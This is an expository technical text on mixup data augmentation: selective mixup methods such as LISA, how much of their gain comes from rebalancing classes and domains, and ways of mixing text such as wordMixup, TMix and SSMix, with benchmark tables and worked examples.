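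The evidence for the claim about vanilla mixup is a plot of the features, with no separate score. The nearest measured case is the paper's own variant, which blends well-separated classes less strongly. Without a penalty on the size of the features, this variant let through 30.4%, against 28.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. With the penalty, ordinary mixing let through 25.0% and the paper's variant 23.9%. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and apparently matters more here than choosing how strongly to blend each class. Mixing with the penalty also did better than the untouched network.

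## Choosing pairs by class and domain, and the rebalancing this causes

Mixing random pairs does not weaken a spurious correlation. Selective mixup blends only pairs that meet a rule, such as having the same class but different domains. LISA, the best-known selective method, had much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on all four standard datasets with a spurious correlation. But a rule for choosing pairs also changes how often each class and domain appears in training, and on some of these datasets that change alone produces most or all of the gain.

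### Two rules for choosing a partner

LISA is short for Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation. Yao and colleagues describe one training step as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and a mixing coefficient λ.
2. Choose one of two pairing rules for the whole batch: the same-class rule with probability $p_{\text{sel}}$, and the same-domain rule otherwise.
3. Find a random partner for each example. Under the same-class rule, the partner has the same label but comes from a different domain. Under the same-domain rule, it comes from the same domain but has a different label.
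4. Blend the inputs and labels of each pair and update the weights.

Both rules separate the type of bird from its background. The same-class rule might blend a duck on a lake with a duck on a lawn, so the background changes with λ but the label is always "waterbird". The same-domain rule might blend the duck on the lawn with a sparrow on a lawn, so the label changes with λ but the background is always land.

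Yao and colleagues drew λ from Beta(2, 2) and chose $p_{\text{sel}}$ by cross-validation. A value of 0.5 worked well on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, which have two domains each. They used only the same-class rule on CivilComments, which has eight domains, and on all five datasets with new test domains. They suggest that the same-domain rule helps most when domain and label are strongly linked, and the same-class rule when there are many domains or the link is weak.

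The coloured digits show what the rules do to a shortcut. As before, code the class $y$ and the colour $c$ as +1 or −1, with a correlation of 0.6 in the training data. Under the same-class rule the partner has the opposite colour, so the blend has

$$\tilde{c} = \lambda c + (1-\lambda)(-c) = (2\lambda - 1)\,c, \qquad \tilde{y} = y$$

Since λ is as likely to be 0.3 as 0.7, the blended colour is as likely to be −0.4 as +0.4 in either class. The average colour is zero in both classes, so the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0. Under the same-domain rule, the colour stays at $c$ and the label becomes $(2\lambda-1)\,y$, which averages zero for both colours, so the correlation is again 0. Even a flexible model given only the colour would learn nothing about the class from these blends.

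### What the theorem covers

Yao and colleagues prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM and vanilla mixup in a simple model with two classes and two domains, which make four groups. The inputs in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance matrix Σ in all four. The two classes are equally common, and so are the two domains, but two of the groups are rare, each with less than a quarter of the data. The central assumption is that the difference between the class means, Δ, is the same in both domains. For bird images, this would mean that waterbirds differ from landbirds in the same way on land as on water. They train a linear classifier with squared error.

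ERM's weights depend instead on $\tilde{\Delta}$, the gap between the class averages in the pooled data. Suppose the first feature is a bird's shape, which differs by 1 between the classes, and the second is 1 for a water background and 0 for land. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have a water background. The gap within each domain is Δ = (1, 0), but the pooled gap is $\tilde{\Delta}$ = (1, 0.9). The covariance between input and label is proportional to $\tilde{\Delta}$ under ERM and vanilla mixup, and to Δ under both LISA rules.

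The theorem holds for every value of $p_{\text{sel}}$, up to an error term that shrinks as the dataset grows. One of its conditions is that Δ and $\tilde{\Delta}$ point in sufficiently different directions, which means that the spurious correlation has to be strong. Another limits how far apart the classes can be:

$$\lVert\tilde{\Delta}\rVert^2 + \lVert\tilde{\Delta}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert \le 4\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]$$

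Both lengths are measured in within-group standard deviations. If λ is drawn from Beta(2, 2), the right side is 1.2. If the two gaps are equally long, each can be at most 0.77 standard deviations, and the best possible classifier would be right only about 65% of the time. The proof therefore covers only classes that overlap heavily. LISA may well do better than ERM outside these conditions too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

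The error term is small only if the inputs have far fewer features than the rare groups have examples. Waterbirds has 56 examples of waterbirds on land, while the ResNet-50 that Yao and colleagues trained computes 2,048 features for each photograph. Under similar conditions, a second theorem extends the result to a new domain in which the classes differ by the same Δ.

Neither theorem compares LISA with ordinary training on balanced groups, and the formulas in the proof leave little room between the two. Let δ be the difference between the averages of the two domains within a class. Up to scale, both LISA rules give the weights

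$$w = (\Sigma + a\,\delta\delta^\top)^{-1}\Delta$$

With λ drawn from Beta(2, 2), $a$ is 0.08 for the same-class rule and 0.42 for the same-domain rule. For ERM on four equally large groups, $a$ is 0.25. If the domain difference is unrelated to the class difference, $a$ has no effect and all three methods learn the best possible weights. In this model, balancing the groups removes the spurious correlation as thoroughly as blending does.

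### LISA's scores

Yao and colleagues compared LISA with two methods that also use group labels but don't blend examples. Upweighting gives small groups more weight in the loss, and group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
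| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 72.6 |

LISA had the highest score on every dataset except Waterbirds, where group DRO was 1.4 points ahead. Its score on Colored MNIST was close to the limit of about 75% set by the deliberately wrong labels. LISA lowered average accuracy on the other three datasets, by 5.2 points on Waterbirds, 2.5 on CelebA and 3.0 on CivilComments. Upweighting and group DRO also lowered it, because all three methods reduce accuracy on common groups somewhat to improve it on rare ones.

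LISA also made the network's raw scores less informative about the domain. On Colored MNIST, a simple classifier predicted the colour from these scores with 58.4% accuracy under LISA, compared with 82.9% under ERM. On Waterbirds, the accuracy fell much less, from 95.0% to 90.3%.

The next table covers the datasets whose test domains do not appear in the training data. Its "within groups" column shows results for a control that blends only pairs with the same class and domain.

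| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Mixup within groups | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 75.5 ± 6.7 | 77.1 ± 6.5 |
| FMoW (later years) | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.7 |
| RxRx1 (new laboratory batches) | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 0.2 | 31.9 ± 0.8 |
| Amazon (new reviewers) | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 53.8 ± 0.6 | 54.7 ± 0.0 |
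| MetaShift (new backgrounds) | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 51.9 ± 0.7 | 52.7 ± 0.5 | 54.2 ± 0.7 |

LISA's gains over ERM are between 0.9 and 6.8 points, much smaller than on the datasets with a shortcut. The largest gain, on Camelyon17, is about as big as the spread between runs. With ten runs of each method, it is probably more than chance, but LISA is not reliably better there than mixing within groups. On RxRx1, LISA is 7.5 points better than mixing within groups, so blending cells from different batches does seem to help.

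On MetaShift, LISA's advantage over ERM grew with the size of the shift. Yao and colleagues varied how far the dogs' backgrounds in the training set were from the test backgrounds. LISA led by 1.2 points at the smallest distance (81.3% against 80.1%) and by 4.3 points at the largest (37.5% against 33.2%).

### How a pairing rule changes the training set

LISA's same-class rule always pairs a red digit with a green digit of the same class. Putting both digits into the batch without blending them would be enough to bring the correlation between colour and class to zero, because each class would then be half red and half green.

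Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, analyse this rebalancing for pairing rules in general. The first example in each pair is drawn from the original dataset, while the rule determines the distribution of the second. The network therefore trains on the average of these two distributions, whether or not the pairs are blended.

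The Waterbirds dataset consists of 77% landbirds and 23% waterbirds. If each example must be paired with one from the other class, the first members of the pairs are 77% landbirds and the second members are 23% landbirds, so landbirds make up exactly half of all members. This rule balances the classes in any two-class dataset.

With more than two classes the balancing is partial. If $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ and each partner is a random example from the other classes, the new share is

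$$p'_k = \frac{1}{2}\Big(p_k + \sum_{i \ne k} p_i\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_i}\Big)$$

Suppose three classes have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each example is mixed with a random example from a different class. The partner comes from the largest class with probability 0.3 × 0.6/0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.32. That class's share after mixing is the average of 60% and 32%, or 46%. The other two end up at 39% and 15%.

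Teney and colleagues prove that pairing examples from different classes always makes the class shares more even, unless they are already equal. Their proof uses a slightly different formula, which is correct if one first picks the partner's class, with equal chances for all the other classes, and then picks an example from it. The three shares then become 40%, 32.5% and 27.5%. The choice between picking the class first and drawing from all examples of other classes matters more when there are many classes. With 172 classes, picking the class first roughly halves each class's distance from an even share, whereas drawing from all the other examples barely changes the share of a class that has only a few per cent of the data.

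The rule "different domain" evens out the domains in the same way. "Same class" alone and "same domain" alone leave the group shares unchanged, but combining conditions can change them a lot. The following table shows each group's share in training on Waterbirds, calculated from the dataset's group sizes. The shares that Teney and colleagues measured are within two percentage points of these.

| Pairing rule | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
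|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% |
| Different background | 49.2% | 7.4% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Different class | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| Same class, different background | 38.4% | 38.4% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Same background, different class | 37.1% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 12.9% |

Balancing only the backgrounds makes waterbirds on land even rarer, and balancing only the classes leaves both rare groups at 2.5%. LISA's two rules completely remove the correlation between bird and background. Pairing birds on the same background raises waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 37.1% of the examples, so the network sees each of the 56 photographs of them about 32 times as often as under ERM.

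The table is also consistent with the poor result of DomainMix, which pairs examples from different domains. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 53.0%, compared with 63.7% for ERM.

Rebalancing helps only if the test data are also more balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues call this shift between training and test data a "regression toward the mean" and found it in all five datasets they studied. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, it comes from scoring models by worst-group accuracy, which gives a rare group as much weight as a common one.

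### Choosing pairs without blending them

To separate the effect of rebalancing from that of blending, Teney and colleagues trained networks on the selected pairs without blending them. They put both members of each pair into the batch and dropped half of the examples at random to keep the batch size the same. Any difference from ERM then comes from the changed proportions of classes and domains. They ran all combinations of class and domain rules with and without blending, nine times each, on five datasets. Earlier studies of selective mixup had left out this control.

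On Waterbirds, the best rule for choosing pairs was "same background, different class". It gave similar worst-group accuracy with or without blending, and did no better than drawing the four groups equally often. Most of these tests trained only a linear classifier on the features of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50, but training the whole network gave similar results.

The yearbook dataset does show a benefit from blending. The task is to tell male from female portraits, with training photographs from 1930 to 1970 and test photographs from 1970 to 2010. Without blending, only rules that included "different class" improved on ERM. With blending, "different class" didn't help, but "same class" clearly did. Since the same-class rule leaves the class shares unchanged, this gain must come from the blending. Combining same-class blending with an equal number of portraits from each class gave the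 best result.

The team also measured how far each rule moved the yearbook training set towards the test set, in its class shares and in its images. Rules that moved it closer generally gave higher accuracy. The relationship was reversed in the two earliest test periods. This fits the explanation, because the classes in those periods were even less balanced than in training.

On arXiv, a dataset of paper titles to sort into 172 subject categories, the benefits of selecting pairs and blending them added up. Every pairing rule beat ERM even without blending, vanilla mixup also beat ERM, and blending selected pairs did better than selection alone. Drawing all 172 categories equally often greatly reduced accuracy, because the test set is still far from balanced. The team also trained one model on the exact class shares of the test set, which a real user wouldn't know. Its accuracy was close to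 what the trend across the other methods predicted, so most of these methods are probably correcting for label shift.

The results were similar on the hospital records in Wild-Time, where the task is to predict whether a patient will return within 15 days. The more common outcome makes up 78.2% of the training set and 66.5% of the test set. Choosing partners from the other class worked exactly as well as drawing the two classes equally often, and blending improved the result slightly. In the best versions, the common outcome made up 64.3% of the examples, close to its share of the test set, and blending the pairs worked about as well as training on both members separately.

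On CivilComments, the best pairing rule was "same identity group, different class". It was clearly ahead of the other blended versions, but it scored higher without blending. None of the versions beat drawing every combination of group and class equally often. Teney and colleagues list CivilComments among the datasets where mixing is useful, but their own results for the best rule contradict this.

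These experiments were small enough to run on a single laptop, with a two-layer language model for CivilComments and a tenth of the arXiv data. Large networks might benefit more from blending, since they can more easily memorise the few examples that a pairing rule repeats. But the comparisons between methods are fairer than most, because the team ran every method in the same code. They found that published scores for the same method and dataset often differ considerably, and that the LISA code contains unexplained constants.

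The theory predicts that selective mixup should do harm when the test set is less balanced than the training set. Teney and colleagues tested this by swapping the yearbook periods, training networks on portraits from 1970 to 2010 and testing them on the older ones. The methods that had improved accuracy in the original direction now lowered it. The swap also reversed every other change between the periods, such as hairstyles and photographic quality, so class balance may not be the only cause. Still, the result shows that a pairing rule won't necessarily help just because the test data differ from the training data.

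### How much of LISA's gain is rebalancing

Yao and colleagues concluded that LISA's gains come from removing spurious correlations and not from extra data, partly because vanilla mixup scored much lower on the datasets with a shortcut. However, the two methods in that comparison also differ in how they balance the groups. The published LISA algorithm draws the first example of each pair from the training data without rebalancing, but in the experiments on these datasets, every training step drew one batch from each group, whatever the group's size.

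LISA is more fairly compared with methods that also give extra weight to the small groups. Yao and colleagues ran upweighting on its own, with vanilla mixup, and with mixup within groups. The second column of the table shows the part of LISA's gain over ERM that upweighting achieves without blending. The other columns give worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Share of LISA's gain from upweighting alone | Upweighting and vanilla mixup | Upweighting and mixup within groups | LISA |
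|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 90% | 71.8 ± 0.1 | 71.6 ± 0.2 | 73.3 ± 0.2 |
| Waterbirds | 95% | 85.6 ± 1.0 | 87.1 ± 0.6 | 89.2 ± 0.6 |
| CelebA | 86% | 88.0 ± 0.3 | 87.8 ± 0.6 | 89.3 ± 1.1 |
| CivilComments | 80% | 66.1 ± 1.4 | 69.3 ± 1.1 | 72.6 ± 0.1 |

Upweighting alone achieves 80% to 95% of the improvement. LISA's lead over the best upweighted method is 1.5 points on Colored MNIST, 1.2 on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments. The leads on Waterbirds and CelebA are about the size of the spread between runs. The Waterbirds lead is also compatible with Teney and colleagues' finding that blending adds nothing there.

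Once the groups have equal weight, vanilla mixup helps on some datasets and hurts on others. Adding it to upweighting raised the score by 5.8 points on Colored MNIST and 4.7 on CelebA, but lowered it by 2.4 on Waterbirds and 3.1 on CivilComments. LISA scored higher than this combination on all four, which is some evidence that choosing pairs carefully matters even when the groups are balanced.

The two studies disagree about CivilComments. Yao and colleagues found a gain of more than three points from LISA, while Teney and colleagues found that blending did harm. LISA blends comments of the same class about different identity groups, whereas the best rule for Teney and colleagues pairs comments of different classes about the same group. Yao and colleagues also used a larger language model and trained all of it. Training the larger model on LISA's pairs without blending them would settle the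 matter, but neither study did this.

LISA gave no consistent benefit on data that were balanced from the start. When Yao and colleagues equalised the group sizes, LISA scored 73.2% on Colored MNIST, 87.1% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, while ERM scored 73.7%, 88.1% and 86.1%. They read this as support for their explanation, because there was no longer a spurious correlation to remove, but it supports the rebalancing explanation equally well.

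Rebalancing can't explain LISA's results on Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, because Yao and colleagues paired examples there by class alone, which leaves the proportions of the classes and domains unchanged. LISA still scored 5.9, 1.3 and 5.4 points higher than vanilla mixup, respectively, although the Camelyon17 figure varies a lot between runs. Together with the yearbook result, this is the best evidence that same-class blending helps on shifted data even without rebalancing. By contrast, blending within classes barely helped in the 2017 ablation on unshifted CIFAR-10.

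### When the rare group itself changes

Balancing relies on the rare training examples being similar to those the model is later used on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests what happens when they aren't. In its version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear glasses in testing. In Colored MNIST, the digits of one rare group are upright in training and rotated 90 degrees in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on these changed datasets.

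| Dataset | Group DRO | LISA | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 42.9 ± 10.0 | 71.8 ± 2.8 |
| Waterbirds | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 79.1 ± 1.8 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 60.6 ± 1.1 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |

LISA scored 12.6 points below group DRO on Waterbirds and 23 points below it on Colored MNIST. On CelebA both methods scored about 60%, down from almost 90% on the original data. The best method extends group DRO by moving each example's features a small distance during training in the direction that increases the loss, and further for smaller groups. This prepares the network for examples beyond those in the training set, whereas LISA's blends always lie between two training examples.

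Group DRO's high score on Waterbirds is partly an unintended result of the test design. Three species labelled as waterbirds in the original dataset are landbirds, and restricting the rare group to other birds made that group's test easier. With corrected labels, group DRO does better on the original test than on the changed one. The wrong labels don't explain LISA's lower score, because both methods were evaluated on the same changed test.

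### Other pairing rules

SelecMix (2022) chooses pairs by much the same rules as LISA. It blends examples of the same class that differ in a biasing feature, such as the background, or examples that share the feature but differ in class. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes it as mixing examples that go against the bias with examples that follow it, and notes that this improved accuracy on shifted data even when some labels were wrong. Teney and colleagues didn't test SelecMix, so it is unknown how much of its gain would remain without blending. InterpoLL (2025) applies a related idea to language models.

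*SelectMix* has a similar name to selective mixup but is meant for training with wrong labels. It mixes doubtful examples with more trusted partners. If the label errors in the doubtful examples average out, and the average label error among their partners is at most ε, the average error in the mixed label is at most (1 − λ)ε. For example, it is at most 0.015 when λ = 0.7 and ε = 0.05.

UMIX, also from 2022, combines mixup with openly unequal weights and needs no group labels. It pairs examples at random, but estimates from the course of training how uncertain the network is about each one, and gives uncertain examples a larger weight $w$:

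$$w_i\,\lambda\,\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),\,y_i\big) + w_j\,(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),\,y_j\big)$$

With equal weights, the loss is the ordinary mixup loss. A rare example that the network often gets wrong, such as a waterbird on land, gets more weight. The same weighting can emphasise mislabelled examples, which are also hard for a network to fit.

FIXED, the method of Lu and colleagues, pairs the examples in each batch at random and blends their features, which are trained to carry little information about the domain. It also adds a loss that penalises examples closer than a set distance to the decision boundary. This pushes the classes apart, so a blend of two classes is less likely to fall in the region of a third. Random pairing leaves the proportions of classes and domains unchanged, so any gain must come from the features, the blending or the extra loss.

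Regression tasks, where the label is a number, have no classes to match. C-Mixup, another 2022 method, instead prefers partners with similar labels. The probability of choosing example $j$ as the partner of example $i$ is proportional to

$$e^{-(y_i - y_j)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where σ sets how similar the labels should be. If the task is to estimate people's ages and σ is 10 years, a 30-year-old is about 3,000 times as likely to get a particular 31-year-old as a partner as a particular 70-year-old. The aim is to make the mixed labels more accurate. Halfway between a face of 30 and a face of 70 is a blurred double image that need not look like a person of 50, while a blend of two faces aged 30 and 31 can hardly have a badly wrong label. The analysis by Liu and colleagues gives a reason for this too, because the error of a mixed label grows with the square of the distance between the two inputs,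 and examples with similar labels often have similar inputs.

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* also covers SelMix, which fine-tunes a trained network for a chosen measure of performance, such as accuracy on the worst class. It uses the network's gradients to decide which classes to mix, so the rule changes during training. In effect, the method also chooses the training proportions.

Selective mixup has also been applied to educational testing. A computerised adaptive test chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers. In *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained to choose the questions tends to give easy ones to students who usually answer correctly and hard ones to students who usually don't. The test then overestimates the ability of strong students and underestimates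 that of weak ones.

Their method divides students into three groups by the share of questions they answered correctly, with cutoffs at 40% and 60%. It matches each student in the top or bottom group with the middle-group student closest in estimated ability. It then takes one question from each student, both answered correctly or both answered wrongly, and blends the numbers that describe the questions, such as their difficulty. The blended example keeps the shared outcome as its label, and the method adds its loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the ordinary loss.

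Tian and colleagues tested the method in 16 settings, covering two datasets, four combinations of models and two test lengths. Every student's test data contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, unlike the training data. The method had higher worst-group accuracy than reweighting, which gives rare answers more weight, in 15 of the 16 settings. The median lead was 2.0 points and the largest was 13.6, but the results include no measure of spread. On test data with the usual proportions of correct answers, the method had lower average accuracy than ERM, 66.0% against 69.0% on one dataset and 67.0% against 69.3% on the other.

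Rebalancing would produce this pattern of a gain on balanced test data and a loss on data that resemble the training set. The lead over reweighting suggests that blending may also help. But the team's ablation doesn't isolate the effect of blending, because it compares three ways of choosing which questions to mix and never trains on the chosen questions unblended.

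## How to mix text, whose words cannot be averaged

Mixup averages two inputs number by number. This works for photographs because a pixel can take any brightness between two given values. Words have no such in-between values, so methods for text average the numbers that represent the words inside a network, exchange whole words between two texts, or train a language model to write a sentence that blends two others.

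### Why two sentences have no midpoint

A language network first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The brightness values 0.3 and 0.9 average to 0.6, but nothing on the list lies halfway between "gull" and "sparrow". Numbering the tokens doesn't help, because if "gull" is entry 812 and "sparrow" is entry 1,460, their average is entry 1,136, which could be any word. Kim, Jeong and Cho (2021) point out in *LINDA* that the list has no built-in measure of distance.

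Sentences also differ in length. One can rescale two photographs to the same size, but one cannot stretch a two-word sentence to four words.

Finally, changing one word can reverse a text's label, whereas changing a few pixels rarely changes an image's. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) gives the example of "I love pizza" and "I hate pizza". A label based on the amount of text taken from each source can therefore be badly wrong.

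Two short film reviews illustrate the methods below: "great film", which is positive, and "the plot is dull", which is negative.

### Averaging word embeddings

A network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training, and these can be averaged. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019), in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification*, proposed two ways to do so. Their wordMixup adds zeros to the shorter sentence until both have the same length, then blends the embeddings at each position $t$:

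$$\tilde{B}_t = \lambda B_t^i + (1-\lambda) B_t^j$$

Here $B_t^i$ is the embedding of the $t$-th word of sentence $i$. The labels blend as in ordinary mixup.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, one for praise or blame and one for how closely the word relates to films. With λ = 0.7, the blend is:

| Position | "great film" | "the plot is dull" | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | great (0.9, 0.1) | the (0.0, 0.1) | (0.63, 0.10) |
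| 2 | film (0.0, 0.8) | plot (0.0, 0.7) | (0.00, 0.77) |
| 3 | padding (0.0, 0.0) | is (0.1, 0.0) | (0.03, 0.00) |
| 4 | padding (0.0, 0.0) | dull (−0.8, 0.1) | (−0.24, 0.03) |

Words are paired only by position, so "great" blends with "the" and "dull" blends with padding. The padding also distorts the proportions. The positive review contributes two words at weight 0.7 and the negative one four words at weight 0.3, so the positive review supplies only 1.4/2.6 = 54% of the total word weight, although the label is 70% positive. Kim and colleagues object that it is unclear what a padding token means, either in language or in computation.

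Despite these flaws, wordMixup helped small networks. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of a convolutional network, with embeddings learned from scratch, by 0.5 to 2.5 points on five sentence-classification tasks. With an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 90.5% on TREC, a set of questions to sort by the kind of answer required, such as a place or a number.

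The exception was SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With the embeddings frozen during training, wordMixup lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 77.5% for random embeddings and from 85.7% to 84.5% for pretrained ones. The drop disappeared when the embeddings could change. Similarly, hidden-layer mixup on images lost much of its gain when the layers below the mixing point could not adapt. But freezing the embeddings did little or no harm on the other four tasks, so it does not fully explain the drop.

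### Mixing further up the network

The second method, senMixup, lets the network read each sentence separately and blends the two results. If $f$ turns a sentence into a single vector, the blend is

$$\tilde{h} = \lambda f(B^i) + (1-\lambda) f(B^j)$$

The printed formula omits the first λ. Sentence vectors all have the same size, so differences in sentence length are no longer a problem. In tests with the convolutional network and trainable embeddings, senMixup and wordMixup scored within 0.3 points of each other on every task except TREC, where senMixup scored 1.2 points higher.

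The drawback is that the network never processes a blended sentence. Only one linear layer follows the blending, so the blend's raw scores are exactly the weighted average of the two sentences' raw scores. If the correct class leads by $S$ points for both a positive and a negative review, the positive class leads by $(2\lambda-1)S$ for their blend. Matching a label of 0.7 requires a lead of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which means $S$ = 2.1, and a label of 0.9 requires $S$ = 2.7. For such a pair, senMixup therefore mainly controls how confident the network should be about the two original reviews.

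Sun, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Mixup-Transformer*, did the same with BERT, a language network that Google pretrained on a large amount of text and that users then fine-tune, or train further, for their own task. They blended the output of BERT's final layer with λ fixed at 0.5. If a linear layer follows, an even blend of a positive and a negative review reaches its lowest loss when the two reviews have equal leads in opposite directions, however large those leads are. Fixing λ at one half therefore makes confidence more even across examples without limiting it. Midpoint mixup also pushes towards even confidence in the model of birds with bills and feet.

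Sun and colleagues trained for three epochs and used mixup only in the second half, so that BERT first learned good features for the task. Across eight language tasks and two sizes of BERT, mixup raised the score in 14 of 16 cases, by about one point on average. The largest gain was on RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 71.8%, but the test has only 277 sentence pairs, so the gain amounts to ten more correct answers. They do not report how much scores varied between runs. In *DropMix*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on RTE with several methods, and repeated runs of the same method typically varied by one or two points.

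TMix applies hidden-layer mixup to BERT. For each batch, *MixText* (Chen, Yang and Yang, 2020) draws the mixing layer from layers 7, 9 and 12 of BERT's 12, because earlier research had found that these capture both grammar and meaning, whereas layer 3 was best at surface features such as sentence length.

MixText also replaces λ with the larger of λ and 1 − λ, so the first text in each pair always gets at least half of the weight. This changes nothing on average for random pairs of labelled texts, but MixText also mixes labelled texts with unlabelled ones. It guesses the label of an unlabelled text by averaging the network's predictions for the text and for versions of it translated into German or Russian and back. When a labelled text comes first, the larger λ ensures that its label counts for at least as much as the guessed one.

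When TMix mixes below the top layer, BERT processes a blended text, which it doesn't do in senMixup. But a middle layer still holds one vector per token, so the problem of matching positions returns. BERT also adds marker tokens at the start of a text and between two sentences. Yoon, Kim and Park (2021) suspect in *SSMix* that blending these markers with ordinary words loses the boundary between the sentences. That would matter on tasks such as RTE, where the model must judge how the two sentences relate.

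On a pretrained network, averaging seems to add little. Kong and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning of BERT with embedding mixup on twelve text-classification tasks, and the results never differed by more than half a point. *Sibylvariant Transformations* tested TMix on six datasets at three sizes each, and it scored below training without augmentation in 16 of the 18 cases. It scored higher only on two topic datasets with ten examples per class.

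### Exchanging words between texts

CutMix avoids blurred images by pasting a piece of one photograph into another. SSMix does the same with text, and chooses the pieces by their importance to the prediction:

1. Run the network on both texts and measure how strongly the loss responds to each token's embedding $e_t$. This quantity, $\lVert \partial \ell / \partial e_t \rVert$, is the token's saliency.
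2. Find the least salient run of tokens in the first text and the most salient run of the same length in the second. The length is about a tenth of the first text, and at least one token.
3. Replace the first run with the second.
4. Set the label by the share of tokens. If $s$ of the $n$ tokens come from the second text, the label is

$$\tilde{y} = \Big(1-\frac{s}{n}\Big)y_A + \frac{s}{n}\,y_B$$

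If two of ten tokens come from the second text, for example, that text accounts for 20% of the mixed label. The paper's pseudocode reverses the two weights, which would give most of the label to the text that supplied two tokens. Training takes about twice as long as with other mixup methods because this method calculates the saliencies.

Counting tokens to set the label works badly in SSMix, because the method picks the words that matter most to the second label and then weights that label only by how many there are. The second label therefore always gets too little weight. In an example from Kong and colleagues, SSMix replaces "is" in the positive sentence "Food in this restaurant is delicious" with "bad" from the negative sentence "The environment is bad", which gives "Food in this restaurant bad delicious". One word in six is new, so the label is 83% positive, although the sentence now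 contains one word of praise and one of complaint.

Yoon and colleagues report that SSMix generally beat mixing in hidden layers, but most of the differences are tiny. On the version of TREC with 47 question types, accuracy was 86.7% without mixing, 90.0% with embedding mixing, 90.2% with TMix and 90.2% with SSMix. They first trained BERT without mixup, then continued training with it, and reported the best accuracy from either stage, so no mixing method could score below the network it started from.

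Kong and colleagues reran SSMix on twelve tasks. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on seven and did worse on five, mostly by less than the spread between runs. The clearest gain was again on TREC, from 96.6% to 97.5%. Their own method, DropMix, exchanges parts of the embeddings rather than words. One of its four variants exchanged the complete embeddings of salient words and scored lowest on eleven of the twelve tasks. Variants that could exchange only some of the numbers in a word's embedding did better, perhaps because part of the word then remains.

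Some tasks have a whole sequence as their answer, such as translation. *Sequence-Level Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (*Sequence-Level Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (2020)) combines two pairs of input and output sequences. In its hard form, each position takes its token from the first sequence with probability λ and from the second otherwise:

$$\tilde{x}_t = m_t x_t + (1-m_t)x'_t, \qquad m_t = 1 \text{ with probability } \lambda$$

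The output sequences are mixed in the same way, but with separate random choices. Suppose a German translation accompanies each review: "toller Film" and "die Handlung ist langweilig". The input draw might give "great plot is dull" and the output draw "die Film ist langweilig" ("the film is dull"). The target mentions a film that is no longer in the input and omits "great". Each sentence contributes its intended share of words only on average.

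The soft form removes this randomness by keeping both tokens at every position, with weights λ and 1 − λ. A network multiplies each token's one-hot vector by a table of embeddings, so averaging the one-hot vectors is the same as averaging the embeddings. On the input side, the soft form is therefore wordMixup. The target at each position is a soft label over two words. The target still pairs words by position, although a translation may put them in a different order.

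Cao and colleagues note that another method, also called SeqMix, is meant for labelling each word in a sentence, for instance to mark the names of people and organisations. It blends the embeddings and replaces each blend with the nearest real word. According to Jin and colleagues, it then keeps only the sentences that a separate model scores as plausible.

Replacing a blended embedding with the nearest word tends to undo the blending. Suppose all words are the same distance $d$ from one another. A 70/30 blend of two words is $0.3d$ from the first, $0.7d$ from the second and $\sqrt{1-0.7\times0.3}\,d = 0.89d$ from every other word, so the nearest word is the first. Real embeddings are not so evenly spaced, and the result can be nonsense. *SegMix* (2023) gives examples, including the phrase "second three in 1995" and a sentence in which one word has become an unused placeholder from BERT's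 vocabulary. It attributes these errors to mixing names with ordinary words, and proposes mixing only meaningful segments.

One can also join two whole texts. *Sibylvariant Transformations* describes three versions. TextMix puts one text after the other, SentMix also shuffles the sentences, and WordMix shuffles all the words. The label is again weighted by each text's share of the tokens, so joining the two film reviews gives a label that is 33% positive.

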